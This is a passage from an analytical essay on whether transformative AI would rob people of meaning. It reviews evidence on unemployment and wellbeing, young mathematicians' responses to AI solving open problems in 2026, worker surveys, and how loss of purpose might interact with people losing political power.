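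Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that daily feelings and life satisfaction also improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level, even though the payments had raised household incomes by about 40%. Participants worked one to two hours less a week, and the share who took part in the labour market fell by 4.1 percentage points. They used the extra time mainly for leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

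It isn't clear why the gains faded. People may have got used to having more money. Miller and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have taken on higher rents and debt payments, which they might struggle to afford once the money stopped. A guaranteed income for life wouldn't create that problem. Lottery winners keep their prizes, which may be why their wellbeing stayed higher.

The experiment shows that extra cash doesn't reliably make people happier for long, even when they have little money. It can't show what happens when cash replaces a job, because most participants who had jobs kept them. Its wellbeing results cover satisfaction, feelings and mental health, but not purpose.

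### Replacing income and replacing meaning

In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, a short piece about transformative AI and wellbeing, the economist Ioana Marinescu draws the broader conclusion from the experiment that income from lost jobs would be easier to replace than the happiness and meaning people get from them. Governments already know how to send people money, and they would have more to send if AI made the economy much more productive, but they have no comparable way to provide meaning.

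Marinescu also points to a pattern in Stevenson's research, where people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives but less likely to say their lives have meaning or purpose. She notes that this doesn't prove that wealth undermines meaning. Poorer countries tend to be more religious, for instance, which could account for some of the difference.

The cash experiment gives her claim only limited support because it tested extra income rather than replacement income. Other studies support it better. Danish workers died at a higher rate after their plants closed, despite Denmark's strong welfare state. Chan and colleagues report that when unemployed Germans reach retirement age, their life satisfaction rises significantly even though their income and daily routine stay almost the same, so something other than money must have been making them unhappy.

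Still, money matters a great deal to people who lose their jobs. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose the daily structure, social contact, status, regular activity and shared purpose that work gave them. David Fryer thought lack of money caused most of the harm, because people can't plan their lives without it. Creed and Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed Australians. Financial strain best predicted their well-being, but status, structure and shared purpose also mattered. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets.

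Loss of meaning seems smaller than the harm of unemployment as a whole, because much of what unemployed people suffer comes from poverty or the fear of it. A rich society could prevent that suffering if it shared its wealth. Only the rest would count as loss of meaning, and some of that is shame.

Marinescu thinks people could find meaning in a world without jobs if they had the right attitude. Her example is Hirayama, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*. He works with great care and takes pleasure in trees and old cassettes. She argues that his life is meaningful because he appreciates everyday things and feels he is serving other people, not because of the job itself. His appreciation would survive automation, but his sense of service might not, because nobody would need him to clean if a robot kept the toilets cleaner.

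She is also less optimistic than the example suggests. Wages push people to take jobs, but nothing similar would push them to find what makes their lives worth living, so many might never find it. The participants in the cash experiment spent most of their extra time on leisure, which fits this worry, but they gained only an hour or two a week, which is too little to build a new life.

### Stigma and usefulness

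All these people were studied in societies where most working-age adults had jobs. If being without a job when most others have one makes people feel like failures, as Scripter suggests, the studies exaggerate how badly people would fare in a society where nobody had a job.

There is good evidence that being out of work hurts people less when others don't expect them to work. Unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives at retirement age, when they still had no job but now belonged to a group that nobody expects to work. A wider European study found a 23% fall in depression when people passed the early retirement age, without any significant increase in government payments or social activities. Unemployment also does more harm in countries where people are more strongly expected to work. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel found that it hurts people less when their partner, other adults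 in the household or people of the same sex in their region are also unemployed. Chan and colleagues infer that people might suffer less if AI put nearly everyone out of work than if it displaced only some of them.

But the stigma would last for years before it faded, because during the transition some people would lose their jobs while their neighbours kept theirs. Marinescu expects something like this, because she thinks AI won't be able to do physical work cheaply for some time. High unemployment can also lower the wellbeing of people who still have jobs, perhaps because they feel insecure. And mortality after Danish plant closures rose more where local unemployment was high, which is the opposite of what we would expect if stigma caused most of the deaths.

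The prospect of finding another job also matters. In *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being*, Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025) found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction most among people who doubted that they would work again. People with good prospects became more satisfied with some areas of their lives, such as leisure. After transformative AI, almost nobody could expect to be re-employed. Yet the Germans who reached retirement age had also given up looking for work, and they felt better for it. It may be worst to keep wanting a job you can't get, as the biologist might for the rest of her life.

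These studies also give too optimistic a picture of deep redundancy, because unemployed people, retirees and spouses can still be useful to someone. They cook for their families, look after grandchildren and help at food banks. Older volunteers benefit more when they feel appreciated, which suggests that being useful is part of what helps them. In deep redundancy, a machine could do all of these tasks better, and no group in the research has lived like that.

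How much this matters depends on how useful people need to be. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but those who become a child's main carer often end up with more stress and lower wellbeing. So people seem to need only a little usefulness. If an occasional afternoon with a grandchild is enough, and the child still prefers her grandmother to a robot, people could keep much of the meaning in their lives even when machines are better at almost everything. Nobody has tested whether the benefit disappears when the helper knows the help is unnecessary.

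Most retirees can also look back on decades of work that somebody needed, and they may draw meaning from that past in a way that a 20-year-old who has never had a job couldn't. We have almost no evidence about a generation that grew up without any prospect of work. The Gulf states aren't an example, even though their governments had plenty of money, because so many of their citizens had public jobs.

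### How large the loss could be

These studies allow a rough estimate of the loss in shallow redundancy, when only paid work has gone. Suppose someone starts with a life satisfaction of 75 out of 100, close to the American average. The size of her loss depends on how far her rating falls and on which rating represents a life of zero value.

| Fall in life satisfaction | Value lost if 0 is worth nothing | Value lost if 30 is worth nothing |
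|---|---|---|
| 4.7 points (German layoffs, first month) | 6% | 11% |
| 8.6 points (earlier meta-analysis, assuming a 20-point standard deviation) | 11% | 19% |

All four figures are below the 22% threshold for a 10% risk of catastrophe but above the 2% threshold for a 1% risk, even if half of the fall comes from poverty and stigma. These comparisons assume that the loss is permanent and affects almost everyone, but most retirees return to their earlier level of wellbeing.

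The estimate based on sense of purpose is lower. The best guess from the German layoffs is that sense of purpose hardly falls, and at the bad end of the range it falls by about five points. If people started at 75 and meaning made up 40% of what makes life good, a five-point fall would be a loss of just under 3%. A loss of between 0% and 6% therefore seems plausible for shallow redundancy, with larger losses for people who built their lives around their work.

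These figures are averages, so the harm to people like the biologist could be several times larger. If one person in five lost a third of what made her life good and everyone else lost nothing, the average loss would be only about 7%.

These results don't settle the question for someone who thinks meaning is objective, but they weaken the claim that people would notice a loss of meaning and be miserable.

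The harm from deep redundancy can only be estimated by comparison with unemployment. If a life satisfaction score of 0 means a life worth nothing, deep redundancy would have to reduce life satisfaction by about two to four times as much as unemployment does now to reach the 22% threshold. The loss would also have to be permanent and affect nearly everyone, even after governments had dealt with the poverty and stigma that account for part of the harm from unemployment today.

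## Fields where AI already does the valued work

In 2026, mathematicians came close to the position of the imaginary biologist who loses her field to AI. An AI system disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. In September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and in October it released more than 700 solutions to other open problems. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three young mathematicians at MIT, recount these events in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. They wanted to know how people at the start of their careers felt about what had happened.

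### What young mathematicians said

The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October and drew answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Almost everyone replied before OpenAI released the 700 solutions. Of the respondents, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

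That figure measures career prospects rather than meaning, since a student may expect universities to hire fewer people and still love the subject. The question also didn't mention AI, and young scientists have had other reasons to give up on academic careers. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026) describes a March 2025 survey of American biomedical researchers, taken while the government was tightening its policies on science funding and foreign students. A third of those who had expected to stay in academia no longer did.

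The mathematicians also answered questions more closely related to meaning. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI, and 10% felt more motivated. If AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 mathematicians would feel "very unhappy" and six "very happy". A Hindi news report, Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, adds that 59% worried about whether mathematics would still be an interesting and meaningful career over the next ten years, and 69% worried that research funding would move from universities to AI companies.

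Brandenberger et al. call the survey an informal temperature check. They shared it through colleagues, email lists and group chats, so people upset about AI may have been more likely to reply. But even if people who had lost motivation were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, about 63% of the wider group would still have lost motivation.

The written answers show more clearly what respondents thought they were losing. One spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a shorter one. That respondent now feels that "coming up with technical proofs is meaningless" and works on more conceptual questions. Another, who had used AI to solve several research questions, was excited to see the answers but missed the struggle. A third loved sharing unfinished work but had become afraid to, in case somebody gave the problem to an AI.

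One respondent worried that AI had devalued papers that took countless hours to write before AI could do such work. This answer suggests that AI could also spoil people's pride in what they have already done, and retirees may draw meaning from their decades of useful work.

Much of the distress comes from competition for jobs. One respondent would have preferred never to use AI for mathematics but feared falling behind colleagues who did. The risk that AI would solve the problem first had discouraged another from pursuing at least two projects. These pressures might disappear if nobody had to compete for academic posts, but other worries would remain. One person asked what value they would bring in five or ten years, even if a university hired them next year. Another sometimes let AI explain difficult arguments and found that each time made it harder to work through the next one alone, the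 kind of decline in ability that perfectionists fear.

Some respondents didn't mind. One said pushing the frontier forward had been exciting but "never the main point", because they just wanted to know the answers. Another thought it inconsistent to call mathematics beautiful and then quit because a machine does it better. Both attitudes fit Bostrom's idea that people can find meaning in appreciating what is good without having to produce it.

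Interviews from July 2026 were more cheerful. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in Philadelphia and was surprised by how many were optimistic. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, expected people to devise new theories while AI filled in the technical details. Deng thought that as AI improved, people would count more of the work as technical but enjoy mathematics as much as before.

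Deng's plan works only if AI always leaves something harder for people to do. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, doubts it will, since people used to say AI would never do research mathematics. The interviews took place before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution. Some of the interviewees were prominent professors, and one of them, Jeremy Avigad, said younger mathematicians were generally more anxious because they were less established.

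A few survey respondents thought AI's threat to human survival mattered more than its effect on mathematics. One compared mathematicians' angst to a dinosaur's fear that the shadow of an incoming meteor will spoil a trip to the beach. Another found it hard to worry about whether mathematics would be rewarding in ten years when there might be no people left to do it. Tsimerman has joined OpenAI's safety team and is using the publicity from his medal to steer others towards AI safety. These are only a handful of people, but they put survival first even though they stood to lose work they had devoted years to.

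### The loss of discovery

According to Graeme Archer in UnHerd, the most detailed account of losing meaning comes from Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student at the University of Victoria. Hampshire's *The Dark Night of Mathematics* describes "a profound spiritual crisis" after about a week in which AI produced counterexamples to several well-known conjectures.

Hampshire thinks creating new mathematics matters most, because he sees it as one of the ways people have reached the divine. Other mathematicians had tried to console themselves that people could still learn, teach and admire mathematics, and even write proofs for fun, but he thinks these matter less. Learning old mathematics can also move him, but only because he is following a path that another person discovered. A machine's proof could be just as beautiful, but he would not be following a person's path when he read it.

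Hampshire asks readers to imagine an author who has just begun a story. A demonic librarian reads her mind, finishes the story in a million ways and picks the best one to publish. The author could carry on writing, but Hampshire can't see why anyone would want to put her through that.

This is one person's testimony, written within days of the events that upset him. Hampshire says he is describing the effect of a worst case, not making a forecast. We can't infer from his essay how common such a crisis is, but it does show that someone can be deeply distressed by more than the loss of a career. It also poses a problem for Lederman's view that discoveries matter for what they bring about, because Hampshire wants to discover things whether or not they are useful, and he doesn't complain that he can no longer help anyone.

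Many mathematicians would say that he puts too much weight on discovery. In September 2026, twenty-five leading mathematicians signed an open letter saying that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). Baker (2026) writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that mathematicians want to find new truths, understand them, enjoy their beauty, be useful and train students. Baker thinks they have long used some of these goals as proxies for others without thinking clearly about the differences.

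A mathematician who cares mainly about understanding could lose very little if AI produces the theorems, and she might even gain, because she would have more to understand. But according to the letter, a flood of true-or-false answers could damage understanding, and one survey respondent expects fewer people to study mathematics once society stops valuing what they know. In that case, even people who don't care about being first to prove a theorem would lose something.

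### Chess, Go and the marathon

A reader replied to Hampshire that the same thing had happened to chess without making people give it up. The computer Deep Blue beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the AI system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. But the science magazine Nautilus reports that more people play chess now than ever. The website Chess.com has passed 150 million members, more people play in-person tournaments, and top grandmasters use chess programs as coaches. Nautilus gives no comparable figures for Go.

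The growth of chess shows that people don't always lose interest in an activity once machines are better at it. But membership figures don't measure how much meaning people get from chess, and the internet has also made it far easier to find an opponent.

Chess players have some advantages over researchers, though. They want to beat another person, and a machine can't do that for them. Each game also starts afresh, so people can always play another one, however many a computer has played. Researchers can prove an old theorem again for pleasure, but they can't be the first to discover it.

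A chess tournament can also ban computers with no worse result than weaker moves, whereas patients would die if hospitals kept a better machine out of radiology. Nautilus makes a similar comparison with running. The fastest car could cover a marathon in about 12 minutes, ten times faster than the best runner, but nobody runs a marathon to get somewhere. An ambulance driver needs to get somewhere quickly, so she would have to give up her job to a faster machine.

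So chess is a good guide only to activities that people value for their own sake rather than for their results. Mathematics is partly like a game. According to Boston Review, the mathematician Pierre Deligne chose his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing." The playing might survive AI as chess did, but Hampshire doubts that anyone would pay for it and imagines doing mathematics in the evenings. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) is more hopeful about jobs, arguing that the way society funds mathematicians has changed before and that students will still need teachers. In deep redundancy, however, a machine would teach them better.

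People also value care partly for its results. A patient may prefer a human visitor for company, as Lederman suggests, but she should want her drug doses decided by whoever or whatever is more likely to get them right. A nurse could therefore keep the work of providing company and lose the work of deciding doses, and how much meaning she lost would depend on which mattered more to her.

The history of watchmaking, another of Nautilus's examples, is less comforting than the magazine suggests. In 1969 Seiko introduced a quartz watch that was far more accurate than any mechanical one, and the Swiss industry nearly collapsed in the 1970s. It later recovered by selling intricate mechanical watches that people buy for the craftsmanship. A craft can therefore survive after it stops being useful, but the recovery did little for watchmakers who had lost their jobs in the 1970s.

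### Which jobs and tasks are exposed

Few people prove theorems or play chess for a living. To see whether AI threatens meaningful work more widely, researchers compare how people feel about their jobs with how much of the work AI could do.

O'Neill and colleagues took their data on meaning from a Payscale survey that 2.7 million workers completed between 2013 and 2015. For each of 417 occupations, they averaged the percentage of workers who were satisfied with their jobs and the percentage who said their work made the world a better place. They compared these scores with estimates of automation published ten years apart.

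| Estimate of automation | Predicted score with no exposure | Predicted score with full exposure | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70% | 53% | 27% |
| 2023 | 60% | 64% | 1% |

So automation no longer threatens mainly the less meaningful jobs. But the 2023 estimates explain almost none of the differences between occupations, so they don't show that AI now threatens mainly the meaningful ones. They also measure something different from the earlier estimates, which give the probability that computers could do a job. The 2023 estimates give the share of a job's tasks that people could do in half the time with the help of language models. A teacher who can prepare her lessons twice as fast hasn't necessarily lost anything, and may have more time for her pupils.

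*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* compares individual tasks instead of whole occupations. Its researchers asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well, giving each task up to five points on each of 33 questions about qualities such as creativity, freedom, happiness, relationships and purpose. They then used GPT-4o to imitate workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks. Using an index based on AI patents, they compared 3,179 tasks that AI was likely to affect with 2,349 that it wasn't.

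Exposed tasks, such as an art director's first sketch of a layout, scored higher on creativity, happiness and the freedom to decide how to do them. Less exposed tasks, such as helping a student through personal problems as a counsellor, scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting people in person, building relationships and social connection.

This pattern is worrying for people who enjoy creative work, but the evidence for it isn't strong. The researchers counted differences as small as 0.1 points on the five-point scale. When they used only ratings from real workers, the result for creativity disappeared, though those for happiness and freedom remained. The workers also rated how meaningful or worthwhile each task felt, and tasks exposed to AI didn't clearly differ from the others. AI may therefore take over tasks people enjoy without disproportionately taking over those they find most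 meaningful.

Workers would prefer AI to take over the tasks they find pointless. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, analysed answers from the same 202 workers about the same 171 tasks. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers' wish to hand it to AI was 0.39 points out of five higher. They also thought pointless tasks needed less human involvement. One nurse, for instance, found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less so.

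If a hospital automated only a nurse's record-keeping and left her the diagnosis, AI would make her job more meaningful. This could realistically happen while AI is worse than she is at diagnosis. Once AI is better at both, the hospital has a stronger reason to automate diagnosis than record-keeping, because diagnostic mistakes do patients more harm.

### How fast it could happen, and how long it might last

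Understanding AI notes that leading models still struggled with arithmetic three years before the congress in Philadelphia. A student who began a doctorate in 2023 might therefore see AI overtake her at research before she graduated. Most of the young mathematicians in the survey lost motivation while they still had their university places, so people can start to lose meaning well before they lose their jobs. This makes a loss of meaning during the transition look more likely, and it could come too quickly for people to plan for it.

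Other fields may change more slowly than mathematics. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* notes that AI tends to be most useful when people can check its output against clear rules, as mathematicians can with a proof. Checking whether a counsellor has said the right thing to a student is much harder. Mathematicians may also have more to lose than most workers. One survey respondent thought most could have earned more elsewhere and had chosen mathematics because they loved it.

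It is too early to know how long the mathematicians' loss will last. The survey began about four months after AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, and nobody has yet published a follow-up. One respondent thought many colleagues were grieving and would feel better with time, as Amodei would also expect. Chess has survived almost thirty years since Kasparov's defeat, but that is weak evidence about people who want their work to produce something new or help somebody.

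Mathematicians also still live in a world where other work needs people. Someone who gives up research can become a teacher or try to make AI safer, and that may help her recover. After transformative AI, there might be no such work left for her.

Better evidence will come from students who start their doctorates knowing that machines prove theorems better than people do. If they find as much meaning in mathematics as earlier students did, the loss may have affected only the generation that lived through the change. But one survey respondent expects mathematics to attract "a different crowd" once AI solves all the concrete problems. A survey of that crowd could understate the loss by leaving out people who wanted to make discoveries and therefore stayed away from mathematics.

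## Whether loss of meaning and loss of power feed each other

The young mathematicians who became discouraged in 2026 could still vote, strike or change careers. If AI did nearly all human work, people might lose that influence along with their purpose. Ranking the two risks separately would then be hard, because money spent on one might also reduce the other.

Losing power might make people's lives less meaningful. People without a purpose might also give up on politics or vote for authoritarian leaders, which would make it easier for others to take power. Or the two losses might only share a cause, since a machine that replaces a worker removes both her purpose and her bargaining power. If that is the only link, the two losses would often occur together, but preventing one would not prevent the other.

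### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control that people have over the systems they live in: explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and implicit control, which comes from being needed. Dockers, for example, can force negotiations today by striking, because ships have to wait outside the harbour. If machines unloaded the ships, nobody would have to negotiate, however long the strike lasted.

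The process starts in the economy. Firms replace workers once AI is cheaper, and firms that refuse lose customers to competitors. As wages shrink, most people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want.

Governments also come to need people less as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rentier states, which live off oil or other natural resources, already depend less on taxpayers and often treat them worse. AI could reduce governments' dependence on people more than oil does, because it could also run ministries and police protests, and a machine wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd unless somebody had built it to refuse.

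Culture changes in a similar way. Until now, an idea could spread only if people adopted it, which put some limit on how much it could harm them. If AI systems write most of the stories, choose who sees them and keep people company, that limit weakens.

Each change also makes the others harder to correct. Companies that earn most of the money can pay for lobbying and favourable coverage. A government that wanted to restrain them would depend on them for revenue, and voters who were used to AI making decisions might not object. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

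*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That is a serious gap, because people have the most leverage at the start. Dockers and nurses, for example, could strike or vote for limits while their employers still need them. But they would have to recognise the danger early and act together, and each firm would still gain by automating first.

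Politicians court pensioners because they vote, even though few of them earn wages and they couldn't disrupt much by striking. This may seem to contradict the argument, but pensioners vote in states that still depend on their children's work. We can't infer from their influence how much a vote would count in a state that depended on nobody's work.

### What losing power would add

Kulveit and colleagues write about influence, and applying their argument to meaning takes a further step. Much of the loss of meaning would happen even if people kept their power. The imaginary biologist's patients stopped needing her when AI learned to design better drugs, whether or not her government still listened to her. Even if her vote counted, she wouldn't use it to get her old role back, because people would die without those drugs.

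Losing power could still make the loss of meaning worse. Retirees who felt they had to stop working fare worse than those who chose to stop. Similarly, a population that voted to hand its work to machines might cope better than one whose employers and rulers made the decision. Some people also find meaning in public life. A woman who spends her evenings campaigning for a new bus route would lose some of that meaning if the council no longer had any reason to read her letters.

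Political power matters most if people need it to recover from a loss of meaning, since entrenched rulers could refuse to bring human jobs back. But people might also recover as their children grow up not expecting to be needed and find other things to care about. That kind of recovery needs no political power, so it could happen even under a dictatorship.

So work on power concentration protects meaning partly, by keeping people's options open, but it doesn't help with the biologist's problem.

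### Status, fear and voting

Political scientists have studied something close to the opposite effect, in which people who lose their place in society help put authoritarians in power. They began by asking why many workers harmed by automation have supported right-wing populists rather than parties that promise more welfare. These populists claim to speak for a pure people against a corrupt elite and often campaign against immigration.

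Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, suggest that people who vote for the populist right feel society no longer respects them. They used a 2009 survey of fifteen countries that asked people to place themselves on a ten-point social ladder. After adjusting for income, education, occupation and employment, the predicted chance of voting for the populist right was about 6% for a voter of medium-high standing and about 11% for one of medium-low standing.

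Gidron and Hall offer several explanations for the association. Voters who have lost standing may want to punish the government in office. Those with few other sources of pride may respond to talk of national greatness. People who feel that their status is under threat often become more hostile to outsiders. These explanations are plausible, but Gidron and Hall stress that an association can't establish causation. People's sense of their standing also depends partly on how satisfied they are with their lives, so general unhappiness could both lower it and produce a protest vote.

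The trend over time is less certain. Gidron and Hall found that men without a college education had lost standing relative to others in ten of twelve countries since around 1990. Oesch and Vigna (2021), in *A Decline in the Social Status of the Working Class?*, used the same series of surveys for eight countries, checked it against another series, and reported conflicting evidence for such a decline. If workers' standing has not fallen, low status may still help explain who votes for populists, but it can't explain why the populist vote has grown.

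Better evidence comes from following the same people over time, as Kurer (2020) did in *The Declining Middle* with routine workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Routine jobs are the kind that computers can most easily take over, and they make up 25% to 30% of employment in rich democracies. Workers who held on to a shrinking occupation became more receptive to socially conservative and populist parties, while those who lost their jobs tended to make economic demands instead. In an earlier version of the study, Kurer reported that support for these parties faded once people left routine work, whether their new situation was better or worse.

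Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) likewise describes the core supporters of far-right parties as people who feel they have something to lose. *Who Is Left Behind?* concludes that falling behind other people's incomes, rather than becoming poorer, drives support for the radical right. A worker can get a pay rise every year and still fall behind if everyone else's pay rises faster.

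Older German evidence fits less well. *Climate of Hate* reviews research that links unemployment itself to far-right voting. In one study of the 1932 election, unemployed people tended to vote for extreme parties, including the Communists and the Nazis. A later study found a link between unemployment and the Nazi vote in 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930. High unemployment also frightens people who still have jobs, which would help reconcile some of these results with Kurer's. And the unemployed of 1932 were desperately poor, so their votes are a bad guide to what people would do in a rich society that supported them.

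None of these studies measures meaning directly, and a person's status can differ from how meaningful she finds her work. A respected senior official, for example, may find her work pointless. The research suggests that people react politically when they fear for their place in society. Such fear is likely during a transition to transformative AI. If Kurer is right that the reaction fades once people leave their old jobs, it may be weaker in a society where hardly anyone has worked for thirty years.

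People might also stop taking part in politics. In later work on support for radical parties of the left and right, Gidron and Hall found that people who lack social contact or respect are more likely to feel alienated from mainstream politics, and either to abstain or to vote for a radical party. This is the closest evidence for the idea that people without a purpose would let others rule them, but it too is a correlation, and people who feel ignored may have good reason to think voting is useless.

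### What workers value, and how they vote

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, tries to connect this research to meaning. Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, starts from the idea that a government can replace someone's wages without replacing what else the job gave her. The income she would need before she willingly stopped working comes to this:

income needed = salary + (non-monetary value of working − non-monetary value of life without the job) ÷ value of an extra unit of income

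If a worker who loses her job to automation worked only for the money, a government can fully compensate her by paying her old salary. If the job also gave her purpose, company or recognition that she can't find elsewhere, the same payment leaves part of her loss uncompensated. This might explain why welfare payments haven't done more to calm the political reaction to automation.

The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The Indian respondents were mostly educated, urban office workers, so they don't represent the country. Workers rated how much they valued different aspects of a job, and Jacobs sorted 6,224 of them by what they valued most.

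About 33% of workers valued work mainly for its own sake (for purpose, learning or a contribution to society). Another 26% worked mainly for pay and benefits, 23% for the company of others and a sense of belonging, and 17% for status. The shares were much the same for rich and poor workers, and purpose mattered most to 33% of craft workers compared with 38% of professionals. This counts against the suspicion that mainly professors care about meaningful work.

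The figures probably exaggerate how many people put purpose ahead of pay, though. About a third of the classified workers gave their top score to more than one kind of reward. Jacobs broke these ties by assigning each worker to the reward that fewer workers had scored that highly. When the tied score was the highest on the scale, that reward was never pay. A nurse who gave the highest possible score to both her salary and her sense of purpose was therefore counted as working for purpose.

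The survey then offered people a guaranteed income if they quit, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. About three quarters said they would leave for their full salary or less, while 20% refused even the highest offer. That share was 23% among those who worked for purpose and 14% among those who worked for pay. After adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, those who worked for purpose wanted between 1.9 and 5.8 percentage points more of their salary to quit, depending on how Jacobs treated the people who refused every offer. On an American salary of $60,000, that is about $1,100 to $3,500 a year.

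This modest premium suggests that most people wouldn't find it terrible to leave their present job. But they were imagining a world where they would still be needed. Of the workers who valued purpose, 57% said they would volunteer or care for someone if they lost their job and had a basic income. Of those who valued status, 55% said they would look for other paid work or start a business, which may be why they asked for the least money to quit. In deep redundancy, neither group would be needed for any of these activities.

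Jacobs also asked people which party they would vote for, whether they thought AI would replace them within ten years, and whether they expected it to harm jobs in their industry. In Britain, he also asked whether they thought the political and economic system was rigged. The table shows how the answers varied together, comparing workers whose fears differed by one standard deviation.

| Valued most | Own job at risk: odds of right-wing or populist vote | Industry at risk: odds of right-wing or populist vote | Industry at risk: belief that the system is rigged (UK) |
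|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +3% | −6% | +0.21 standard deviations |
| Purpose | +7% | −18% | +0.23 |
| Company | −9% | −5% | +0.15 |
| Status | +11% | −13% | +0.30 |

None of the figures in the first column of results is statistically significant. In the second column, only the figures for purpose and status are significant, and both point away from the populist right. British workers in all four groups who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to think the system was rigged, and those who valued pay or purpose also wanted more redistribution.

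Jacobs instead emphasises that when workers expected AI to damage their industry, those who valued purpose, company or status became more pessimistic about AI's effect on national politics than those who worked for pay. The difference was real but modest, with pessimism rising by about 0.5 standard deviations in the first group and 0.4 in the second. This pessimism doesn't mean they would support a strongman. Someone who thinks AI will harm democracy may be more inclined to defend democracy, and British workers who valued purpose were less keen on tearing down institutions than those who worked for pay.

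Jacobs can't establish what causes what, because each person answered the survey only once. For example, gloomy people may expect the worst from both AI and politicians, or a boring job may teach someone to care only about pay. The survey also recorded what people valued in the jobs they had, so it couldn't show how losing their sense of purpose would change their votes, or whether they would stop voting.

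Anger about AI might protect people's power. While strikes and votes still count, workers who think the system is rigged and want more redistribution could force AI companies to share their profits. Fear of decline seems to have the strongest political effects before people lose their jobs, which is also when they have the most leverage. Either an authoritarian or a party that wanted to tax AI companies or break them up could exploit that fear.

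### Power without purpose, and purpose without power

A country could put its AI companies into a public fund and pay every citizen an equal share of the profits, with working courts and elections that change governments. For this to last, officials and machines would have to obey the voters even though the voters could no longer strike or withhold taxes. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that they would, but it is possible, especially if people set up safeguards while they still had leverage.

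The biologist would be free and comfortable in this country, but still without patients. Politics might give her something to do. An AI adviser could tell her what each policy would achieve, but if it chose for her, it would defeat the point of letting citizens decide. There wouldn't be much of this work, though. In a country of 50 million adults, a national assembly of 500 citizens replaced every month would seat 6,000 people a year, so fewer than 1% of adults would serve over sixty years. If there were also a local council for every 5,000 adults, with fifty new members a year, more than half of adults could serve in that time. Each would have a real say over parks and schools, but only for a year.

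A dictator whose army and economy run on AI could ban machines from nursing, teaching and building, and give every adult a job. A nurse's patients would then depend on her because machines couldn't legally care for them, and some would die of mistakes a machine wouldn't have made. She would have no vote and could go to prison for a joke, but she might find her life more meaningful than the biologist finds hers. This holds even if meaning requires a worthwhile activity, since caring for sick people is worthwhile whoever rules the country. It would be harder to call marching at the leader's rallies worthwhile, even if a man found his purpose in it.

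A dictator who doesn't need a nurse's work could abolish her job at any time. He might keep it because busy people cause less trouble, as oil-rich governments have given their citizens public jobs.

| | People keep political power | People lose political power |
|---|---|---|
| People have useful work | Today's democracies | The dictator's hospital |
| Nobody needs human work | The public fund | Gradual disempowerment |

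Since all four combinations are possible, an analyst can in principle rank the two risks separately. The examples also show that efforts to reduce one risk could worsen the other. A government that hands out all the meaningful jobs gains a way to punish its critics, and a politician who promises to restore people's purpose could use that promise to gain unchecked power. A better way to protect meaning would be to support jobs controlled by many different towns, charities and co-operatives.

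### How much the link adds to the priority of meaning

In the rough model used earlier, the expected loss from power concentration was 0.0285 of the future's value. For loss of meaning, it was 0.038 if the loss was permanent, but only 0.0000038 if it ended after a century.

Suppose that losing meaning makes power concentration one percentage point more likely. With a 95% chance of survival, a 40% chance of losing meaning, and 30% of the future's value at stake, the indirect cost is:

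0.95 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00114

For someone who expects the loss of meaning to be permanent, counting this indirect harm raises the total by only 3%. For a longtermist who expects it to end after a century, the indirect harm is 300 times the direct harm, so a longtermist who dismissed the problem as temporary would have to take it more seriously. But the indirect harm, 0.00114, is still only 4% of the expected harm from power concentration, most of which is unrelated to people's sense of purpose. To be the better investment on these grounds alone, preventing the loss of meaning would have to cost less than a twenty-fifth as much as preventing power concentration.

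The one percentage point is made up, and the research on voting can't supply a measured figure or even establish the direction of the effect. If people who lost their purpose became harder to rule, power concentration would be less likely, and the 0.00114 would count as a benefit. Someone who cares only about the very long run would then have to welcome the loss of meaning, a conclusion few people would accept.

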